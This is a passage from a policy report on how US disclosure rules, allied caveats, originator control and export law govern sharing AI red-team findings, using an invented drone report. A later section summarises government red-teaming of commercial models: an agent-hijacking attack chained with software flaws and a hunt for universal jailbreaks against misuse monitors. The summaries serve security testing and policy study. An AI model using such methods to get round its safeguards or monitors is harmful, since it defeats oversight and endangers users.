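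Britain should easily satisfy some of the five conditions. It is a close ally and, like all other NATO members, has signed a security agreement on protecting shared secrets. Britain's ceiling in Category 2 is classified, but it is very likely Secret or higher.

The risk from a leak is harder to judge and could change over time. Paragraph 3 might become safe enough to share once the Navy has installed a working fix, but by then Britain would have spent months flying drones with a weakness the Americans knew about.

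The rule against disclosing more than necessary could also keep Britain from seeing paragraph 3. If Britain only wants to install the developer's fix, paragraph 5 may be enough. British engineers who want to check that the fix works on their own aircraft would also need the method, so the request should explain how Britain intends to use the information.

The FDO then looks for a precedent. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes this step for arms sales. The FDO checks whether the United States has already agreed to share the same or similar technology with that country. If an existing policy or precedent applies, the military department can usually approve the request without a wider review. If not, the department can adopt a new policy where it has the authority, send the request to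 specialized reviewers, or refuse it.

Several offices can then block the request, a system Pentagon officials described to GAO as "hydra-headed." Stealth technology, satellite navigation, night vision and communications security each have a separate review, and the National Security Agency leads the last of these. If the red team had found a weakness in the drone's encrypted data link, that agency would probably have to approve the disclosure. Any relevant reviewer can reject an arms-sale request, and the NDPC cannot overrule the other reviewers.

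A refusal isn't always final. The officials said they often look for the reason and try to change the request so that the reviewers can approve it. They might substitute a different radio in an arms sale, or drop a paragraph from the drone report.

If everyone agrees, Britain must promise to protect the report, use it only for the agreed purpose and tell the United States about any suspected leak. A standing security agreement normally covers these promises. An American official then gives the report to a representative whom Britain has authorized to receive it, and gets a receipt.

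Approval for Britain would not extend to NATO as a whole, and an official who may give a document to NATO cannot automatically give it to each member separately. In 2007, NATO was the only international organization to which NDP-1 allowed disclosure without an exception. If that is still the case, officials who want to share the report with the Five Eyes have to check the rules for each of the four partners.

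### Why an AI finding may have no precedent

Britain already flies the drone, so the Navy will have made decisions about what to tell the British. These probably cover how to operate and repair the aircraft, but may not mention ways to fool its image software, especially if the officials who wrote them were thinking about engines and cameras. An FDO could argue that the finding is another maintenance problem, but a cautious officer might see it as a new kind of information.

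Officials also have few earlier cases to draw on. DARPA was still building a red team for battlefield AI in 2026, so American officials have probably handled few foreign requests for AI red-team reports. Classified cases may exist, but an FDO in another service might not be able to find them. According to GAO, each military department has its own database, and some FDOs cannot see all the relevant policies and past approvals.

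AI systems also fit awkwardly into the categories. NDP-1 treats development as finished once equipment has passed its tests and entered production or service. But a developer may keep retraining the image software while the drone is in service, so it isn't obvious whether a flaw in next month's version concerns equipment in service or in development. The Navy's manual puts source code under production information, but it predates modern AI and doesn't cover a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Weights are not source code, though someone who has them may be able to copy the model.

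Congress has recognized at least part of this problem. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), part of the annual defense law, ordered the Pentagon to recommend how to update the National Disclosure Policy for artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and other new technologies. The recommendations were due by mid-June 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published them. After submitting them, the Pentagon has up to a year to begin revising the policy. The law has no specific provision on test results, so the revised policy could make it easier to sell an AI system to an ally without making it easier to share a report on the system's flaws.

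The Navy's manual tells officials to consider whether a disclosure will lead other countries to ask for the same thing. If Britain received the drone report, Japan could cite that decision when asking for findings about the image software it had bought. An official willing to trust Britain with the report might still refuse to share it, to avoid Japan's request.

### Different rules for the intelligence paragraph

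If paragraph 4 came from a military intelligence agency, it may belong in Category 8 of NDP-1. If it is national intelligence, it falls under ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 403, *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, which excludes classified military information covered by NDP-1. In either case, the Navy test office cannot release the paragraph on its own authority.

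Under the directive, the head of each intelligence agency appoints a senior disclosure official, who can delegate decisions. An agency that refuses a request must give written reasons. The American office that made the request can then suggest different wording, and the agency must consider whether that would solve the problem. If the agencies still disagree, the Director of National Intelligence decides. Only American agencies can use this appeal process, so Britain would need one of them to take up its case. The military process has no equivalent official with authority over every review.

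The test for release is similar to the one in NDP-1. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* requires an identifiable benefit to the United States and, in general, confidence that the recipient will protect the information. Agencies generally need the Director's approval to release intelligence that identifies a specific source or could endanger a sensitive collection system. The agency might refuse to release paragraph 4 as written but agree to release a sentence telling Britain that the rival probably knows about the weakness. That would help Britain decide how urgently to repair its drones, but even this sentence could endanger the source if very few people in the rival state knew about the weakness.

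### Unclassified findings and export rules

Military officials need approval before they give even controlled unclassified information to a foreign government, and Radin notes that Army rules allow 15 days for that decision. Export law also applies if a finding contains controlled technical data.

This data includes information needed to develop, test, operate, repair or modify a controlled item. Unclassified instructions for retraining the drone's software would probably qualify. The State Department controls exports of military technical data, while the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Pentagon reviews proposed exports for security risks, but DSCU stresses that the Pentagon has no power to authorize them.

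Under these rules, data can be exported without leaving the country. An American who shows controlled data to a foreign citizen in Virginia, or describes it aloud, has exported it. Showing an ally a document instead of handing over a copy therefore doesn't avoid export law.

The procedure depends on who is sharing the data. If the US government provides it as part of an arms sale, the signed sales agreement authorizes the export. That authorization does not cover the manufacturer, so the Navy could send Britain the repair instructions before the engineers who wrote them have the separate license or exemption they need to explain the fix to their British counterparts.

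Public information and most non-technical information are exempt from these controls. If the Navy declassified paragraph 1, a bare warning that the software misses disguised vehicles might count as non-technical, but the images that cause the failure probably would not.

### How long decisions take

The best recent evidence on delays is the GAO audit, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The auditors reviewed Pentagon policies and training materials, interviewed officials at the Pentagon and the State Department, and attended a course for FDOs. They also used a nonpublic Pentagon report from December 2024 that drew on answers from ten defense organizations.

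Most of the figures are officials' estimates, which GAO did not independently validate. They also mostly concern equipment sales, because recent reforms have focused on those. Nobody has published comparable figures for test reports.

The Pentagon reviews about 7,000 arms-sale cases a year for technology release and disclosure. One official estimated that over 70% continue existing sales, for example with support or updates for equipment a country already has. FDOs can usually approve these under existing policies. If that estimate is right, fewer than 2,100 cases a year need further review.

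The search for a precedent can take from a few days to a year. Officials said that less than 10% of requests are delayed at this stage, and that those usually involve a new technology. A request for an AI red-team report could well be delayed for the same reason, so the good record on routine cases is only mildly reassuring.

If the request needs an exception, the NDPC has 10 days to review it. Under the Navy's 2007 manual, staff were to allow 90 to 180 days or more for a request that needed an exception or another agency's decision, and 30 days for one the Navy could decide alone. Both figures could be right, since the committee's 10 days do not include the time officials spend preparing the case and consulting other offices.

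Staff shortages make the delays worse. The Navy estimated that it was short of 126 full-time employees for this work. Six of the ten organizations in the internal report said they had missed review deadlines and blamed some of the delays on a lack of staff. Some FDOs serve for only six months to three years and often leave just as they become proficient.

A foreign disclosure officer may also lack the clearance to learn why a committee has delayed or refused a request, and so be unable to explain the decision to the ally. If the request concerned an AI system, Britain might not know whether the Americans objected to sharing the method, the source code or something else it could have done without.

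Officials said the Pentagon began a set of 33 reforms in November 2025 and had completed 26 of them by May 2026. They expected to finish the other seven by November 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether it has done so. The wider effort includes common measures of how long reviews take and a possible shared database of past decisions. The database would help an FDO looking for AI precedents, though some officials worry about the security risk of keeping so many sensitive policies in one place.

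### The case for slow review

State Department officials defended the pace of the process to GAO. They said many offices have a legitimate interest in these decisions and the technology is becoming more sophisticated. They also said it is difficult to speed up reviews without making them less reliable, which could be dangerous. Pentagon officials said the process generally works well and most cases go through without delay.

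Radin argues that the process is too slow and restrictive, even for close allies. Even a foreign visit on a fairly harmless subject needs a lot of preparation, and some offices may decide that cooperation isn't worth the trouble. He does not estimate how often this happens, and he accepts that allies' complaints alone do not justify changing policy. Most of the officials who defended the process help to run it.

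The two accounts are compatible if routine requests move quickly and unusual ones get stuck. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some reviews that would normally have taken a year took only weeks, according to one official, and some took hours, according to the internal report. Much of the usual year was presumably spent waiting for someone to deal with the case rather than in deliberation. But officials sped up these reviews by working a lot of overtime and neglecting other requests, and they may also have accepted risks that they would have rejected in peacetime.

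A similar urgency could help Britain if its forces were fighting alongside American ones. Radin points out that Pentagon rules already contain a broad exception for allied forces taking part in actual or imminent hostilities. He suggests using the same approach in other areas, such as space, and letting more people besides FDOs approve disclosures.

A more cautious option for AI findings would be to make some decisions in advance. The Pentagon already writes "anticipatory policies", which set out how to review particular technologies for groups of countries before any of them makes a request. A policy for red-team reports could let FDOs warn certain allies that a weakness exists, while leaving senior reviewers to decide whether to share the method. Officials could take their time writing the policy, and an ally with vulnerable drones would not have to wait while they worked out the principles.

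## National caveats and control after a report has been shared

Suppose the Navy gives Britain everything in the drone report except paragraph 4. British staff keep the copy on British premises, and the Navy cannot see who reads it. What happens to the copy then depends on its markings and on how carefully Britain follows them.

Some of these markings are national caveats, which restrict information to one country's citizens or agencies, or to a few named countries. In military coalitions, the same term means a limit that a government sets on what its troops may do, such as a ban on leaving one province.

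### Eyes-only markings

The British marking is UK EYES ONLY. Statewatch's *Government Security Classifications April 2014* quotes the rule on national caveats from that year's policy. Officials could not send a document with a caveat to a foreign government, or release it to a foreign national even inside Britain, unless the caveat named that country or the originator (whoever produced the information) agreed. The policy gave UK / US EYES ONLY as an example of a caveat that included an ally.

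Britain has since replaced the 2014 policy, so the wording may be different. If the rule has not changed, an American officer on exchange with a British test team cannot read a UK EYES ONLY report without the originator's consent, whatever clearance the officer holds.

Australia has a separate marking that allows for exchange officers. The Australian Department of Defence's *Guide to Assessing and Protecting Official Information* (2025) defines both of the country's restrictive caveats:

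- **AUSTEO** (Australian Eyes Only). Only Australian citizens may have access, though they may hold another citizenship as well.
- **AGAO** (Australian Government Access Only). Cleared Australian citizens may have access, and so may cleared representatives of Five Eyes governments on exchange or long-term posting in the Defence Department or the national intelligence agencies.

With few exceptions, agencies outside that group must treat AGAO documents as AUSTEO. An American on exchange in the Defence Department could therefore read an AGAO report on a flawed image model, but would lose access to it after moving to a civilian department that used the model.

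A third Australian caveat lists the countries that may receive a document, much like the American REL TO. But Australia does not require officials to mark each paragraph. An Australian official who wants to extract the releasable parts of a report may therefore have to ask the originator.

Canada uses CANADIAN EYES ONLY, and New Zealand uses NEW ZEALAND EYES ONLY, or NZEO. As their names suggest, both are meant to restrict information to the country's own citizens. The names do not show whether exchange officers may see the information, so an American office should ask before it posts someone to a Canadian or New Zealand test team.

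### Originator control

Officials put caveats on only some documents, but originator control applies to everything that one government gives another in confidence. The recipient may not pass the information on without the consent of whoever produced it. Officials often call this the third-party rule when it applies to sharing with a third country.

British officials need the originator's consent before they send classified information abroad, according to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020). They also need a demonstrable business reason, agreed security arrangements, and a recipient who needs to know the information and is able and willing to protect it. If the document is Secret, they add "UK" to the front of the marking so that foreign readers can tell the information is British, according to the UK government's *Working at SECRET*.

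Britain accepts similar limits on what it receives. British officials may use an ally's classified information only for the purpose for which the ally provided it, unless the originator allows another use. They must also keep the ally's marking rather than replace it with a British one. Even unclassified information from an ally may not go to a third country or the public without the originator's specific permission. If the Navy declassified paragraph 1 and sent it to London without publishing it, Britain would still need permission to pass it on.

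Who may read a shared report also depends on nationality. A British citizen with a second nationality may usually read an ally's classified information without the ally's approval, provided there is no conflict of loyalty. At the Confidential and Secret levels, someone who is not British usually needs the ally's written consent. If a British company that maintains the drone's software employed foreign engineers, it could not assume that they may read the report just because Britain has it.

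Australia's rules are similar but clearer about who decides. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2024) requires the originator's written approval to release a Secret document, as well as a decision by an official in the requester's chain of command. If Australia has a security agreement with the recipient, a colonel or a civilian of equivalent grade can make that decision. Without an agreement, the request must go to a one-star officer or equivalent and then to a senior security official, and staff should allow 15 to 20 business days for the last step.

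### What the security agreements promise

The agreements that support these exchanges set out how each government will protect the other's secrets. They do not oblige either government to share any. Britain's agreement with Hungary, which took effect in October 2024, is a recent example. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement concerning the Protection of Classified Information* (2026), the recipient must:

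- protect the information as well as its own at the matching level;
- leave the classification unchanged unless the provider approves a change in writing;
- use the information only for the agreed purpose;
- get written approval before giving it to a third party or the public, subject to national law.

The recipient may share the information among its own government departments that need it for their work. Britain's defence ministry could therefore send a Hungarian finding to a British civilian AI agency without asking Hungary, unless Hungary had attached a tighter condition.

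Neither Britain nor Hungary can use the agreement to demand a document. The same is true of Canada and Japan under their *Agreement on the Security of Information* (Government of Canada, 2026), which took effect in January 2026. That treaty gives the two countries a safer way to exchange their own findings, but it does not entitle Canada to give Japan American findings.

Britain's 2020 list of general security agreements had eight countries, none of them in the Five Eyes. Other instruments cover Britain's Five Eyes partners, such as a 2018 defence arrangement with Australia that officials updated in March 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024) tells companies to share under "the principle of originator control" and shows how the two countries' markings correspond.

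Australia has a classification level called PROTECTED, just below SECRET, that has no exact British equivalent. British suppliers must treat a PROTECTED document as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the more sensitive kind of ordinary British government information, and add some extra safeguards, but they do not need a security clearance for their premises. An Australian office that worries about this can decline to release a finding or ask for stricter handling.

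### Release to NATO

NATO has four classification levels: NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET. A government that contributes a document remains its originator. Alliance staff and member governments can circulate it among people who have a suitable clearance and need it for their work. Release outside the alliance requires the originator's consent, and a "releasable to" marking names the partner country or mission that may receive the document.

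Members must also control access within their own countries. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International organizations* requires a formal security briefing before a contractor's employee can see even NATO RESTRICTED information.

Release to NATO is a much bigger step for the United States than release to the Five Eyes, because NATO includes 31 foreign governments and the Five Eyes include four. Most of the 31 would never see the drone report, since they do not fly the drone and have no need to know. But the American official who approves the release gives up much of the choice over which governments see it.

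A NATO release would also miss Australia, which flies the drone and is one of the allies that most need the report. Neither Australia nor New Zealand belongs to NATO. To reach every ally with a stake in the finding, an official would have to add Australia and Japan by name.

Australia faces a similar problem when sharing with NATO members. Its officials may use its security agreement with NATO only for information released in support of the alliance. To give a finding directly to one member under an agreement, Australia needs a separate one with that country.

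### Warning another ally about an American finding

Suppose Hungary buys the drone's image software and British officials, who have read the report, want to warn the Hungarians. Britain's agreement with Hungary would protect the warning on arrival but would not authorize Britain to send it, because the finding belongs to the US Navy and Hungary is not on the release list for any paragraph.

The rule applies to the information as well as the document. If a British official phoned a counterpart in Budapest and suggested testing the software on disguised vehicles, that suggestion would reveal most of paragraph 1 without quoting it.

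Britain could ask the Navy to warn Hungary directly, or to approve a single sentence for release. Either way, American officials would first have to apply the disclosure rules for Hungary, and Hungarian forces would be relying on faulty software in the meantime. If the Navy refused, Britain could do nothing more with the American report.

British testers could instead look for the weakness themselves. If they found it without help from the report, the result would be British, and Britain would be free to share it with Hungary, subject to any promises to the manufacturer. But a team that had read paragraph 3 would know where to look. The Navy could reasonably say that Britain had used the report for an unapproved purpose, and Britain would find it hard to prove otherwise.

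A British test team that expects to advise other allies should therefore keep dated records of its own work, and preferably finish testing before it reads the American findings. This would take time and might mean repeating tests the Americans had already done, but it would also give Britain an independent check on the 41% detection rate.

### A British officer in an American test team

An officer on exchange can lose access to their own work. If a British engineering officer joins the Navy office that tested the drone and drafts paragraph 3 for the US government, that paragraph is American information, regardless of the author's nationality. The officer may work on the text because the Navy has authorized the disclosure for that job. To send a copy to London, they would need a separate decision to release it to Britain.

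An American colleague then adds paragraph 4, which contains intelligence, and the banner becomes NOFORN. The British officer can no longer read the complete report, including the page with their own paragraph, unless someone removes the intelligence.

Corbett and Danoy's proposal to treat Five Eyes staff as dual citizens during their posting would solve this problem while the officer was in the United States. It would not let the officer take the report home, and probably should not. If exchange officers could take home whatever they had worked on, American offices would have a good reason to stop giving them interesting work.

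The officer will still remember how the attack worked. British law gives the Navy some protection, because section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make it a crime to disclose confidential information obtained from another state if the disclosure is damaging. That would deter the officer from talking to a journalist. It seems much less likely to apply if the officer quietly told British drone crews about disguised vehicles, even though that would also break the Navy's conditions.

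In the drone example, the problem is mostly timing. The officer may know about a danger to British forces but have no authority to mention it until American officials approve the Navy's four paragraphs for Britain. After that, the officer can brief British colleagues openly. An exchange agreement could shorten the wait by naming an American official who must decide on urgent safety warnings within a few days.

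### An Australian dataset and an American model

Ownership of the results is harder to settle when allies test a system together. Suppose Australia supplies photographs of its own disguised vehicles, and an American model misses most of them. Both countries could claim the results, because the failure rate describes an American model and the photographs that reproduce the failure are Australian.

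If the photographs are AUSTEO, the test cannot run on an American computer. An unofficial record of changes to Australia's Information Security Manual includes a 2019 rule that agencies must have a process to prevent the export of AUSTEO and AGAO data, textual or not, to foreign systems. To allow the test there, Australia would have to mark the photographs as releasable to the United States. Australia, like the United States, can treat a collection as more sensitive than its parts. A thousand photographs, for example, could show how Australia hides its vehicles even if a single one would not.

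The result of a joint test with Australia may be foreign government information under American rules. A 2009 executive order defines this category to cover secrets that an ally has supplied and information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement requiring confidentiality. The order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information would damage national security. A minor flaw that American officials would have left unclassified in their own test could therefore become classified because Australia helped find it.

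Security agreements do not necessarily settle who may release a joint result. The agreement between Britain and Hungary covers "jointly generated" information and requires both governments to protect it. But its consent rule applies to information that one government provides to the other, and does not specify who must agree before a joint result goes to a third country. Allies would do better to decide this before a joint test. The agreement for each test could, for example, let either government warn others that a weakness exists but require both to approve the release of the method or data.

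They should also decide what may happen to the data afterward. The obvious fix is to retrain the American model on the photographs it failed to recognize. If Australia supplied the photographs only for testing, retraining would be a new purpose and need Australian permission. The retrained model might then go to Japan and to other customers. They wouldn't receive the photographs, but the model's improved performance would come partly from Australian secrets, and perhaps someone could extract some information about the disguises from it. Rules written for documents don't make clear whether Australia should have a say in who receives the model.

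### TORVICE

The closest public example of such a test is TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment. Australia, Britain and the United States held the trial in South Australia in late 2023 under AUKUS, their defence technology partnership. British and American robotic vehicles carried out missions while Australian teams attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their navigation. The governments said the trial was meant to identify weaknesses in autonomous systems under such attacks.

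A finding from this trial would combine two countries' secrets. If an Australian jamming technique had stopped an American vehicle, the finding would reveal both a weakness in American equipment and an Australian capability. Each government would have a reason to keep it from a fourth country, and neither could safely release all of it on its own.

The announcements presented the trial as joint work, and the three governments presumably shared at least some of the results. They do not appear to have published the detailed findings or said who received which data and who may release it. TORVICE therefore shows that close allies will attack one another's robotic systems in a test, but not whether they shared the most sensitive results or how long that took.

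The trial also shows the limits of the Five Eyes as a sharing group. Canada and New Zealand are members but were not among the three governments that ran it. If either wanted the findings, it would probably need consent from the country whose vehicle failed and from Australia, which supplied the attack.

### When a court orders disclosure

A government can keep its promise and still lose control of an ally's information if a court orders disclosure. The best-known case concerns Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian citizen and British resident whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay. His lawyers went to the English courts for documents to support his claim that he had been tortured. In 2008 the High Court's public judgment omitted seven short paragraphs summarizing what American intelligence had told Britain about his treatment.

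The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, fought to keep the paragraphs secret, arguing that publication would break the rule that the originator of intelligence controls its release, and that the United States might respond by sharing less. In February 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered publication. An important reason was that an American judge had already published findings about the same treatment. Miliband told Parliament that the government would have won without that American judgment.

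The case is therefore weaker evidence against originator control than it may seem. The judges took the principle seriously, and the paragraphs did not name agents or reveal secret methods. The government mainly worried about damage to American trust. An enemy could use paragraph 3 of the drone report, however, so a British court would probably be much more reluctant to publish it.

Parliament changed the law in the Justice and Security Act 2013. In civil cases, a court can now consider sensitive material in a closed hearing, where the government's opponent is excluded and a security-cleared lawyer represents their interests. If information comes from or relates to an intelligence service, courts can no longer order the kind of disclosure that Mohamed's lawyers sought. A minister can extend this bar to other information by issuing a certificate on grounds of national security or international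 relations, and a court can review the certificate.

An American report on a drone might need such a certificate, since it would come from a Navy test office and could be held by British engineers who do no intelligence work. The closed hearings are not available in criminal trials, where judges rely on older rules for withholding evidence.

The security agreements provide for this problem but do not remove it. If Hungary is asked or legally required to disclose British information, Hungarian officials must tell Britain immediately and consult it in writing before they decide. Britain can object, but the decision remains with Hungary, under Hungarian law.

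### Whether originator control is enforceable

The Navy cannot recall a copy that Britain has misused, and it would struggle to find out about the misuse. British organizations that hold an ally's classified information must inspect their own security regularly and audit what they hold at Confidential and above. They must investigate suspected losses and report any compromise to Britain's national security authority. Their staff give each printed Secret document a number and register any that they keep for more than five days. But British officials run all these checks, so the Navy depends on their competence and honesty.

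Staff can count copies of a report or search a network for a set of altered images, but they cannot tell from any register whether an engineer remembered paragraph 1 and mentioned it to a Hungarian colleague at a conference.

The main penalty for breaking the rule is that the originator may stop sharing. That is a serious threat to a country that depends on American intelligence, and the reported order in July 2025 to withhold information on the Ukraine peace talks suggests that Washington can cut partners off quickly. The threat is weaker against the United States. If an American office used Australian photographs without permission, Australia could refuse to supply more, but it would risk losing much more intelligence than it withheld.

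Originator control therefore probably protects American findings better than allied ones. A smaller ally such as Australia can compensate by sharing less material, for example by running the American model on its own computers and returning only the failure rate. The United States would then have to trust Australia with a copy of the model.

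## Government tests of commercial AI models: secrecy, company consent and export controls

The US Navy owns the invented drone report, so American officials decide who may read it. A commercial AI model belongs to the company that made it, which has a say in who may test it and what testers may publish.

Armed forces increasingly rely on these models. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directed US national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon has labeled Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a supply-chain risk, and the two are in litigation over the label. Even so, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency (NSA) use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations, according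 to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

A flaw in a commercial model may also affect military tools built on it, both in the United States and in allied countries. The public record on commercial models is much fuller than that on military AI, but it concerns chatbots and software agents. Governments may well be more cautious with findings about weapons.

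### Permission to test, to read and to use

An ally may lack any of three permissions:

- **To test the model.** The company normally grants this, and it may include versions that no customer can buy.
- **To read another government's results.** That government decides under its own disclosure rules, and the company may have to agree as well.
- **To use the model.** The company grants this by selling access, but the US government can restrict it through export law.

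An ally can have test results for a model, ordinary use of it, or special access to test it without having the other two. Anyone can read a report that UK AISI publishes on an American model, even in a country where the model isn't on sale. A government office in Tokyo can use a public model without seeing any test results or having testers' special access. A company that lets British testers attack an unreleased model with its safeguards off has not agreed to let the rest of the British government use it, or to let Britain read what American testers found.

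### What CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. OpenAI gave the testers early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

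At first CAISI thought the two software flaws were useless to attackers, because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have locked out an ordinary customer who tried the same things.

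UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for a wide range of forbidden requests. It found several that worked against the monitoring systems and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, UK AISI thought that finding a universal jailbreak for the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably catch a real attacker.

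Anthropic also gave both institutes access at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers received internal security information and that their findings led the company to change its defenses.

In its account, OpenAI discloses that weaknesses existed, gives one success rate, outlines the method and describes the fixes in general terms, but leaves out the prompts and code that would reproduce the attacks. An allied government with its own AI agents could learn from it to check whether an ordinary software bug becomes dangerous when someone also hijacks the agent.

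Most of the published detail came from the companies, though. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short statement that refers readers to the company posts. A company can choose which weaknesses to describe and has good reason to choose the ones it has fixed, so the posts are weak evidence about how many flaws remained.

They are also weak evidence about how much the two governments told each other. Under an April 2024 agreement, the institutes were to test models jointly and share research insights and access to models. They published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Neither seems to have said publicly whether CAISI gave its unpublished findings on ChatGPT Agent to the British, or whether UK AISI passed its jailbreaks to the Americans.

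In one respect, this matters less than it would for the drone. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so a single fix protected every user, including allied officials who did not know about the flaw. An ally would still need the finding if it had built a similar agent or ran a copy of a commercial model on a closed military network, where fixes may arrive late.

### Why the company's consent matters

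All of these tests were voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from across the US government can take part.

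CAISI's older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Britain makes its own agreements with AI companies. UK AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and one with Microsoft in May, on the same day that CAISI announced its own. Britain therefore needs the company's permission to test an American model, but not normally the US government's. If both governments have promised a company confidentiality, they may also need its consent to compare their results.

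The European Union's AI Office can instead use published law to request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense institute. However, companies are reluctant to open their models to the office because it is a regulator. The law also does not help Europeans read American test results.

### The classified benchmark

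On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The Pentagon acts through the NSA, whose director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."

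Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. This access is subject to nondisclosure terms and protection for the company's intellectual property.

The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate." The order does not mention allied governments. American officials could still release an assessment to an ally through the ordinary disclosure process, but a British official could not cite the order to support a request. A result that CAISI might once have posted online would also now need a decision to release it.

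The order may be more useful to allies who want to use a model. It directs the government to work with developers to select "trusted partners" for early access, and the wording doesn't limit these partners to Americans.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She doubts, however, that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. An ally that learns only that a model fell below the threshold cannot know what the testers tried.

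Because the benchmark measures capabilities and not weaknesses, withholding a result mainly costs an ally warning time.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Five Democratic senators wrote on August 3 to ask for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary.

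CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. That month the government released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Allies may have learned more in private.

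### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, in an article by Amrith Ramkumar titled "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow." According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

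In his June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible."

The halt does not seem to have covered foreign models. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, on July 8, and a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed two weeks later. The Associated Press therefore overgeneralized when it reported, in a November story on ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research.

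As far as the public record shows, the center has stopped publishing assessments of American models, which were already rare. NIST's list of its work doesn't appear to include a full assessment of a named American model after the joint test of o1 in December 2024.

The reports on Chinese models show the kind of information allies are missing. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack networks or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

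The Kimi report includes American models mainly for comparison. With their safeguards off, the strongest completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. A Canadian official can learn from this that the best American models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not how hard it is to bypass their safeguards.

An ally may also want to know how independent the center is. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and in November it had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could make the center soften its findings to suit the industry, though others think a closer link to the president could bring it more money and influence. An ally with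 doubts could check the center's results with its own tests, but only if the AI company agreed.

### The export order of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 went to a more limited group of users.

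Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, with no exception for allies. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a license to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, and would face financial penalties for failing to comply.

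Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known case of the US applying export controls to a specific frontier model.

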